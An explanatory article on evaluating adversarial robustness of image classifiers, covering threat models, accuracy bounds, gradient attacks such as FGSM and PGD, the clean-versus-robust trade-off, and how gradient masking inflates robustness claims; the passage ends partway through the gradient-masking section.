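# Reporting clean and adversarial accuracy together, and how obfuscated defences produce false robustness claims

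## What a robustness claim states and what an attack can measure

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A robustness claim gives the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly under a stated kind of alteration. This number usually comes from an attack, a program that searches for harmful alterations but can miss some.

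An adversarial example is an input altered within agreed limits so that the model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the best-known case, a photograph of a panda given to GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection. Each pixel value was moved up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record once GoogLeNet has converted the file to real numbers. A person sees no difference, but the label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

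### The limits on the attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly with its defence switched on. Every other figure needs a statement of how far the attacker may go. Write a picture as a list of values between 0 and 1, and the alteration as a list δ of the same length. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2}$$

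The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Papers also write the ℓ∞ budget as 0.031 or, on the 0-to-255 scale, as 8. A robustness figure for one distance can't replace a figure for the other, because each budget allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget could change a single value by 0.5, which is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

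The budget is one part of a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

- **Goals.** An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, and a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder thing to claim, because the attacker has more ways to win. Sometimes only one error matters: a malware author wants the malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the reverse.
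- **Capabilities.** For pictures these are usually the distance, the budget and direct control of the pixels. For malware a small distance may be beside the point, since what the attacker must preserve is the program's behaviour.
- **Knowledge.** This runs from nothing but the model's outputs to every detail of the model and its defence.

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. They concede that distance budgets match real threats poorly, since real attackers don't have to stay within 8/255. They defend using these budgets on the grounds that a model that fails within such a small one will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. However, a model that withstands attacks within the budget may still fail against that attacker.

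### The worst case and its bounds

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model f classifies correctly under every alteration the threat model allows. For n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ:

$$\text{true robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and x + δ must remain a valid picture. Because the score is a minimum over δ, an input scores 0 if even one allowed δ makes the model wrong.

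That minimum is hard to compute. With a budget of 8/255, each value in an 8-bit picture can take up to 17 levels, so one CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Random sampling doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

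What evaluators can do is bound the figure from both sides. Take one test input and ask four questions about it:

1. Does a proof show that no allowed alteration changes the correct answer?
2. Is the model right under every allowed alteration?
3. Is the model right on the unaltered input and on every altered version that the attacks produced?
4. Is the model right on the unaltered input?

A yes to any question forces a yes to the one below it. A valid proof leaves no exceptions, whatever holds for all allowed alterations holds for the few that somebody tried, and question 3 already includes question 4. Counting the yeses over the whole test set and dividing by n gives

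$$\text{certified accuracy}\le\text{true robust accuracy}\le\text{adversarial accuracy}\le\text{clean accuracy}$$

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks actually run. Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs for which there is a proof that the model classifies them correctly under every allowed attack. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, uses the same denominator.

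The ordering holds only when all four figures refer to the same inputs, budget and defended model. Its last step also requires counting an input as an error if the model misclassifies it even without an attack. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack counts only if the model classified the original input correctly. An evaluator who excludes inputs that were already misclassified gets a higher robust accuracy from the same experiment.

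For small networks, we can see all four numbers together. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turned the search for a harmful alteration into an optimisation problem that a solver can solve exactly, and applied this method to classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each column below is a separate network of the same design, trained for its own ℓ∞ budget. The figures are 100% minus the published error rates. PGD is the standard attack explained later, and the certificates come from an earlier, looser method of proof.

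| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.11% | 95.77% | 88.60% | 73.87% |
| Adversarial accuracy (PGD) | 95.89% | 90.46% | 77.30% | 60.78% |
| True robust accuracy | 95.62% | 89.32% | 74.21% | 51.02% |
| Certified accuracy (earlier method) | 94.18% | 82.50% | 64.97% | 37.51% |

At the smallest budget, it hardly matters which figure is used. At the largest, the attack overstates robustness by almost ten points and the certificate understates it by more than thirteen. Exact answers like these remain rare. These networks had 4,804 of the units that make the problem hard, and their training happened to make proofs easy, at about 3.5 seconds per picture for ε = 0.1. A network with the same layout but trained differently took about 136 seconds per picture, and some pictures were still undecided, so its true robust accuracy is known only to lie between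 92.79% and 95.79%. Croce and colleagues judge that exact methods do not scale to large enough models.

(Names vary between papers. Tjeng and colleagues call the exact figure "adversarial accuracy", and the "robust accuracy" in the RobustBench ranking is what an attack measured. A reader has to check which quantity stands behind the word.)

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Running another attack adds altered versions to question 3, which can change a yes to a no but never the reverse. A better attack can only lower the figure, and the evaluator can't tell from the figure how much lower it could go. A successful attack is stronger evidence because anyone can check it by feeding the altered picture to the model and looking at the label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry, in which an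 attacker needs one method that works while a defender has to show that none does.

### How the standard attacks search

Attackers use the loss L(θ, x, y), which training reduces, to choose among possible alterations to an input x. The loss is small when a model with parameters θ gives the correct label y a high probability, and large when it does not. Attackers can't rely on the predicted label alone, because it doesn't change as an alteration brings the model closer to an error, only when the error occurs.

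The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, is a list with one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value alone increases. Raising a value slightly increases the loss if its entry is positive, and lowering it slightly does so if the entry is negative. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

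The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the original picture, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of that sign. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step, as in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). That paper stresses that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the best alteration.

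Tiny changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 input values and ε = 0.007, the shift is 1,050 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a simple linear classifier, the one-step attack is the worst case, and it raised the error rate of their model for telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

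In a deep network the gradient at x describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x, so one long step may land somewhere unhelpful. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard test. With the gradient taken at the current picture xᵗ, the update is

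$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any picture outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. In practice:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
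3. Apply the projection. Under ℓ∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then perhaps restart from another random point. The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist such attacks and then tested it at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The network was the same throughout, so the ten-point gap between the weakest and strongest of these attacks comes from the attacks. One-step attacks can also yield accuracies that no network could keep against a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale, although an attacker who may move every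 value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey.

At ε = 0.4 in the table above, PGD missed a harmful alteration for nearly one digit in ten. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This seems a fair reading for networks like theirs, but the table shows that it isn't a general guarantee. Their experiment also could not rule out rare, isolated alterations that do far more damage.

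Both attacks use the gradient to choose the direction of every step. If the gradient is zero, its sign is zero and the image never changes. If the gradient is mostly noise, successive steps undo one another. In either case the evaluator records a high adversarial accuracy, even if a well-chosen alteration would have fooled the model. Gradient masking is any condition in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not help an attacker find them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from how a defence is built, and they distinguish several types.

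### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and its defence, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The report calls everything in between gray-box.

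In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the model's internals builds adversarial examples on a substitute and submits them to the real model, hoping that both make the same mistakes. The result can depend heavily on the substitute. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 7-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when run directly, 64.2% when the examples came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. An evaluator who had only the last result would have concluded that the attack had almost no effect.

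An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test. Having white-box access doesn't make an attack adaptive. An evaluator who runs PGD with default settings against a new defence may have that access without using it, and Carlini and colleagues consider such a test of very limited value.

They also reject any claim that depends on the attacker not knowing how the defence works. This dependence is called security through obscurity. Its opposite is Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

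Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough to test, and their example includes an accuracy, a distance metric, a budget and the attacker's access. A complete claim in that form might be that the defended model classifies 90% of the test images correctly under any ℓ∞ alteration of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. This claim is about true robust accuracy, so it covers attacks that nobody has written yet. An attack that lowers accuracy on those images to 89% without exceeding the budget refutes it.

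## Why clean and adversarial accuracy must be reported as a pair

Adversarial accuracy alone doesn't show how well a model performs when nobody attacks it. Clean accuracy can't be lower than adversarial accuracy, so a model with 50% adversarial accuracy could have any clean accuracy from 50% to 100%. At 50%, the model would be useless for most purposes, while at 100% it would make mistakes only under attack.

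### How a single figure misleads

If a classifier for ten equally common classes answers "cat" to every picture, no alteration changes its answer, so the attack success rate is 0%. But it is right about only one picture in ten. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a classifier *robust* at an input if its answer stays the same under every alteration within the budget, and *astute* there if that answer is also correct. The "cat" classifier is robust everywhere but astute on only 10% of its inputs.

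The same arithmetic can make a weak model look better than it is in cases less obvious than that classifier. Models A and B below are invented.

| | Always "cat" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 10% | 95% | 60% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| Attack success, counted over inputs the model first got right | 0% | 47% | 25% |

Out of every 100 pictures, A classifies 95 correctly before the attack and B classifies 60. The attack flips 45 of A's 95 and 15 of B's 60, so its success rate is 47% against A and 25% against B. By this measure B looks almost twice as safe, yet A is right more often both with and without an attack. Attack success rate favours B because it excludes the 40 pictures B had already got wrong. The drop from clean to adversarial accuracy is misleading in the same way, at 45 points for A, 15 for B and zero for the "cat" classifier.

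Adversarial accuracy alone gives the correct ranking here, but it doesn't distinguish A from a model with 52% clean and 50% adversarial accuracy. Nor does clean accuracy alone distinguish A from a model with the same clean accuracy that fails under every attack.

It helps to split the errors under attack into two parts:

$$\text{adversarial error}=\text{clean error}+\text{share classified correctly until the attack flips it}$$

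This is 50 = 5 + 45 for A and 55 = 40 + 15 for B. The two models fail about equally often under attack, but A fails mostly because attackers can flip its answers, while B fails mostly because it often misclassifies inputs even without an attack.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) start from the same identity for true robust accuracy. They call the second part the boundary error, which covers inputs on the correct side of the model's decision boundary (the line where its answer changes) but within ε of it. An evaluator can count the clean errors on a test set exactly, so doubt about the strength of the attack affects only the boundary error. If a better attack flipped ten more of A's pictures in every hundred, the split would become 5 + 55.

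Zhang and colleagues also built an example in which choosing by adversarial accuracy alone favours a classifier that ignores its input. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, cut into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no clean errors. However, every number lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always change the classifier's answer, and the split is 0 + 100. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a split of 50 + 0, and therefore the better adversarial accuracy.

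### When robustness is worth its price

With both figures we can ask which of two models will be right more often in use. Suppose attackers alter a share q of the inputs and the rest arrive untouched. Then

$$\text{accuracy in use}=(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{adversarial accuracy}$$

An ordinary model might have 95% clean and 0% adversarial accuracy, and a robust one 85% and 55%. The robust model is 10 points less accurate on unaltered inputs and 55 points more accurate on altered ones. If q is the share of inputs that attackers alter, the two models are equally accurate overall when 10(1 − q) = 55q, which gives q = 10/65, or about 15%. Below that share, the ordinary model is right more often. If attackers altered one input in a thousand, it would be right 94.9% of the time and the robust model 85.0%.

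This calculation assumes that all errors cost the same. If an error on an altered input costs k times as much as an error on an untouched one, the break-even share becomes

$$q^*=\frac{10}{10+55k}$$

With k = 10, the robust model is the better choice once attackers alter 1.8% of inputs, and with k = 100 the threshold is 0.18%. If errors under attack matter only a tenth as much as ordinary errors, the threshold rises to about 65%. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which will mostly encounter regular street signs. Its designer might be tempted to give up on robustness if it made the car misread more of those signs.

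The inputs to this calculation are less certain than the formula suggests. The share q depends on what attackers choose to do, and they may attack more once they learn that it works. The 55% is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If a better attack brought it down to 30%, the break-even share would rise from 15% to 25%, with errors on clean and attacked inputs weighted equally. If a better attack brought it down to 0%, the defence would not be worth using at any share. The 0% for the ordinary model may be too pessimistic, since real attackers often know less than the evaluator did. I would use the formula mainly to check whether a decision is close.

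The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current model, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. A larger training budget generally makes the model more robust to strong attacks but lowers its clean accuracy more. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with five different budgets and tested each version with 20-step PGD. The last column applies the break-even formula to their figures, at equal costs.

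| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 | Share of altered inputs above which it beats the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 0.00% | |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 9% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% | 19% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 25% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 40% |

Giving up the first two points of clean accuracy raises adversarial accuracy by more than twenty points, but giving up the last four and a half raises it by fewer than seven. A ranking by adversarial accuracy would put the bottom row first, but if errors on clean and altered inputs are equally harmful, that version is the best choice only when attackers alter more than 40% of the inputs. If errors on altered inputs are ten times as harmful (k = 10), the threshold between the last two rows drops to about 6%.

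### Why robust models lose clean accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether this cost is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that it can be, using a constructed classification task in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.

Each input in their task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

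$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

When p = 0.95, the first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others is mostly noise, with a mean of η for one class and −η for the other, where η is small. Averaging the d weak features removes most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the mean of this average is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to exceed 95% clean accuracy.

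An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03 and the budget is 0.06, which is small compared with the first feature's values of ±1.

The argument covers every possible classifier, and we can follow it by counting. Without an attack, x₁ is wrong on 5% of inputs, and on these it disagrees with the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy may err on only 1% of all inputs, so it can side with x₁ in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Now let the attacker reverse the weak features. On the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right, it now disagrees with the weak features, and these inputs look exactly like the ordinary disagreements. The classifier will therefore side with x₁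 on at most a fifth of them, which is 19% of all inputs. (On the other 5%, everything now points to the wrong class. Getting those right would use up permitted errors to less effect.) In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At 96% clean accuracy, this bound allows at most 76% adversarial accuracy. A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% on both, and adversarial training produces this classifier in this task. More data wouldn't remove the trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution.

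*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack doesn't produce adversarial examples as the paper defines them. Its example is an input of class +1 whose first feature already points to −1. After the attack, both kinds of feature point to −1, so someone who knew the distribution would also expect the label −1. The same objection applies to the stripes of Zhang and colleagues, since a number that has moved into the next stripe has a different correct label. The paper concedes that the objection depends on the definition. The theorem holds if the original label stays correct for every perturbation within the budget, as the usual definition of robust accuracy assumes.

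It matters more whether real pictures resemble these constructions. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between pictures of different classes. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Twice the usual budget (2ε) | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class |
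|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For the last two datasets they left out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures. All the distances exceed 2ε, and a short proof shows that this is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on these data. Suppose any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After an alteration smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the label stays correct. This classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for any budget below r. The proof does not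 apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so any values of the weak features can occur with either label.

I think this answers the claim that the trade-off is inherent in image classification, but it shows less than it may seem to. Under ℓ∞, two CIFAR-10 pictures are 0.2 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, so the separation isn't a demanding condition. The classifier in the proof also measures distances to complete classes, including pictures nobody has collected. A test picture can be far from every training picture of the wrong class and even farther from those of its own class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying distributions, and that how to train such a classifier remains an open question.

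Their experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in making robustness carry over to new images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% adversarial accuracy on its training images but 43.5% on test images. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and often helps with this problem. With TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, adding dropout raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and adversarial accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both figures rose, the version without dropout wasn't at a fundamental limit. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best clean accuracy among the robust networks was still more than seven points below that of an ordinary network. The adversarial figures come from 10-step PGD, so a stronger attack would probably lower them.

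*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise finds that the problem is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training pictures, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added pictures, and eventually the robust models had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ones. This gives some reason to doubt that more data will be enough, but they could not test beyond the full datasets, so we don't know what ten or a hundred times as much data would do.

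Work from 2026 mostly tries to reduce the loss of clean accuracy through better training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training pictures that an attack can get misclassified with less than a tenth of the usual 8/255 budget. Varying the size of the alterations applied to these pictures during training hardly changed the final robustness but did change clean accuracy. Weakening the alterations to the other pictures badly damaged robustness. They conclude that some alterations in ordinary adversarial training lower clean accuracy without improving robustness, which they attribute to a mismatch between changes in the picture and changes in the network's internal representation of it. They report a better trade-off than 14 earlier methods. This is good evidence that some of the loss comes from the training method, but it doesn't show that the loss can be eliminated.

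An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that current robust models lose clean accuracy, and we can measure how much.

### How large the clean cost is now

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, so readers can't see how accurate an ordinary ("vanilla") model, trained without attacks, would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench ranking with several references, including the best published result on the dataset and the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture.

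The choice of reference model makes a large difference. The gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and the best published model reflects both the loss from adversarial training and the older or smaller networks that robustness researchers often use. Comparing models with the same architecture comes closer to isolating the loss from adversarial training. The last column of the table includes only models for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

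| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Best ordinary model | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 99.50% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points (41 of 98 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 99.50% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points (9 of 20) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 96.08% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points (10 of 38) |
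| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 91.00% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points (all 30) |

Some of the reference accuracies need care. The paper's tables give 91.00% as the best ImageNet result, which the text attributes to CoCa, a 2022 model trained on images and text. Two figure captions give 93.58% without explaining the difference, so the tables are the safer source. The tables also list 91.00% as the best result without extra training data. This can't be right if the result is CoCa's, because the ImageNet training set has no captions. Bunzel used a label from the website Papers with Code to identify models trained without extra data, and warns that the label may be imperfect.

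The CIFAR-100 comparison appears to contain a more serious mistake. Where no result existed for the exact architecture, Bunzel substituted a related one, as he did for 94 of the 184 models he matched. He puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its substitute. That implies the substitute's accuracy is 95.34%, which is the figure he gives elsewhere for the same network on CIFAR-10. A related network reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The published same-architecture gap for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points with substitutes included, is therefore probably too large. The exact matches in the table avoid this problem, but there are only ten.

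Other choices make the loss of clean accuracy look too small. The much smaller WideResNet-40-8 substitutes for WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for robust models. About a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 list used extra training data, and the ImageNet references come from an older training recipe. On balance, I'd trust the exact matches as a rough guide, with robust models losing about 4 to 14 points of clean accuracy, depending on the dataset and budget.

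A single research group that trains both versions can make a better-controlled comparison. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, started from ViT-B, a mid-sized image model with 96.26% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench also uses. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 85.04% and raised adversarial accuracy to 41.16%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 86.10% to 64.14%, and adversarial accuracy reached 22.58%.

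The paper's own method also shows why both accuracies are needed. It updates only about 5% of the parameters, to save memory, and the paper reports that on ViT-B it beats full adversarial training under all four attacks tested. Under AutoAttack it scores 41.61% against 41.16%, a gain of 0.45 points, but its clean accuracy is 2.49 points lower. If all errors count equally, it is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 85% of the inputs. The paper gives both figures and says that the trade-off "is not eliminated", but a reader who saw only the adversarial results would be misled about which model to use.

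In Bunzel's July 2026 data, a version of MeanSparse ranks first on all four RobustBench lists. MeanSparse is a 2024 method that modifies a robust network after training, and no model in the data is newer than 2024. The adversarial figures were measured with AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial error = clean error + flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 24.7 = 6.4 + 18.3 |
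| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 12.7 = 4.5 + 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 55.2 = 24.9 + 30.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 37.9 = 21.2 + 16.7 |

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the same ℓ∞ budget. Both figures have risen a lot since then, so researchers have done more than trade one for the other. On ImageNet, more than half of the errors under attack are mistakes the model also makes on clean images. The ImageNet row isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 rows because its budget is half as large and it has a thousand classes instead of ten.

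### Both figures must come from the same system

The pair is only useful if the same system, in the same configuration, produced both numbers. Suppose a defence can't detect which pictures have been attacked, so it blurs every picture before classifying it. If the evaluator measures clean accuracy without the blur and adversarial accuracy with it, the result might be 95% and 55%, but users would never get a system with both, because the blur also affects clean pictures.

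The problem can be harder to spot when the defence has a setting. Hou and Liu's main proposal is a single network that takes the expected attack budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to match. Their headline results on CIFAR-10 are 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% adversarial accuracy at 8/255. The ordinary network's clean accuracy is 95.09%, so robustness would appear to reduce clean accuracy by only 1.24 points. However, for these results they set the extra input to the true budget each time, which was zero for the clean pictures and 8/255 for the altered ones. Keeping the setting fixed gives different pairs of clean and adversarial accuracy.

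| Budget given to the network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| The true one each time | 93.85% | 45.16% |
| Always 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |
| Always 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |

Someone who has to choose the setting before the pictures arrive must choose between the last two rows. With the setting fixed at 8/255, the network still beats the 84.07% clean accuracy and 43.10% adversarial accuracy that the same group got from ordinary adversarial training, so the method may well be an improvement. But its clean accuracy falls by 7.7 points, not 1.2. Hou and Liu also report the fixed setting and list the need to know the threat level as a limitation. They suggest that future work might detect the level automatically. A detector would be part of the defence, so an evaluation would have to count its mistakes on clean pictures and test it against attacks designed to fool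 it.

### Defences that refuse to answer

Some defences reject inputs that look suspicious instead of classifying them, so a result can be right, wrong or rejected. This adds another way to produce a meaningless number, because a system that rejects everything never gives a wrong answer under attack, just as the "cat" classifier never changes its answer.

Most such defences give each input a suspicion score and reject it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and also turns away more harmless inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean inputs rejected, with one point for each threshold. Three points on an invented curve might look like this:

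| Threshold | Clean inputs rejected | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 40% |
| Medium | 5% | 70% |
| Low | 20% | 90% |

The claim "our defence catches 90% of attacks" would be true of this system, but only at the low threshold, where it also rejects a fifth of clean inputs. How bad that is depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, the medium threshold catches 70 attacks and rejects 495 clean inputs. The low threshold catches 20 more attacks and rejects another 1,485 clean inputs.

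Rejections also have to appear in the accuracy figures. Suppose the underlying classifier has 95% clean accuracy and the medium threshold rejects its right and wrong answers equally often. Among the inputs that the system answers, accuracy is still 95%. Among all clean inputs, it answers 90.25% correctly, answers 4.75% wrongly and rejects 5%. If the evaluator publishes only the first figure, the cost of the defence disappears from view. (The over-refusal rate of a language model is a version of the same cost.)

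It is best to report the shares of attacked inputs that a system classifies correctly, classifies wrongly and rejects, because whether a rejection counts as a success depends on the use. A photo-sorting program can leave a suspicious picture for a person to check, but a car that refuses to classify a stop sign still has to do something at the junction. Carlini and colleagues note that in some settings a system may reject adversarial examples but must still classify inputs with simple noise. For such a system, the evaluator should also measure how often it rejects harmless noisy inputs.

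The attacks used to produce the curve have to target the whole system. An alteration that fools the classifier still fails if it triggers the detector, so a competent attacker will look for one that evades both. If the evaluator runs a standard attack that ignores the detector, the curve shows only the share of attacks the system catches when attackers don't know the detector is there.

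## How a defence can defeat the attack and leave the model vulnerable

In a simple example, a classifier takes a single number and answers "positive" if it is 0.5 or more and "negative" otherwise. A preprocessor first rounds each input x to the nearest 0.1. The test input is x = 0.56, its correct label is "positive", and the attacker may change x by at most 0.12.

The preprocessor rounds 0.56 to 0.6, which the classifier labels correctly. Nearby inputs such as 0.559 and 0.561 also round to 0.6, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is exactly zero. PGD therefore leaves x at 0.56 however many steps the evaluator runs, and the input counts as having survived the attack. But 0.44 is also within the budget, and it rounds to 0.4, which the classifier wrongly labels "negative".

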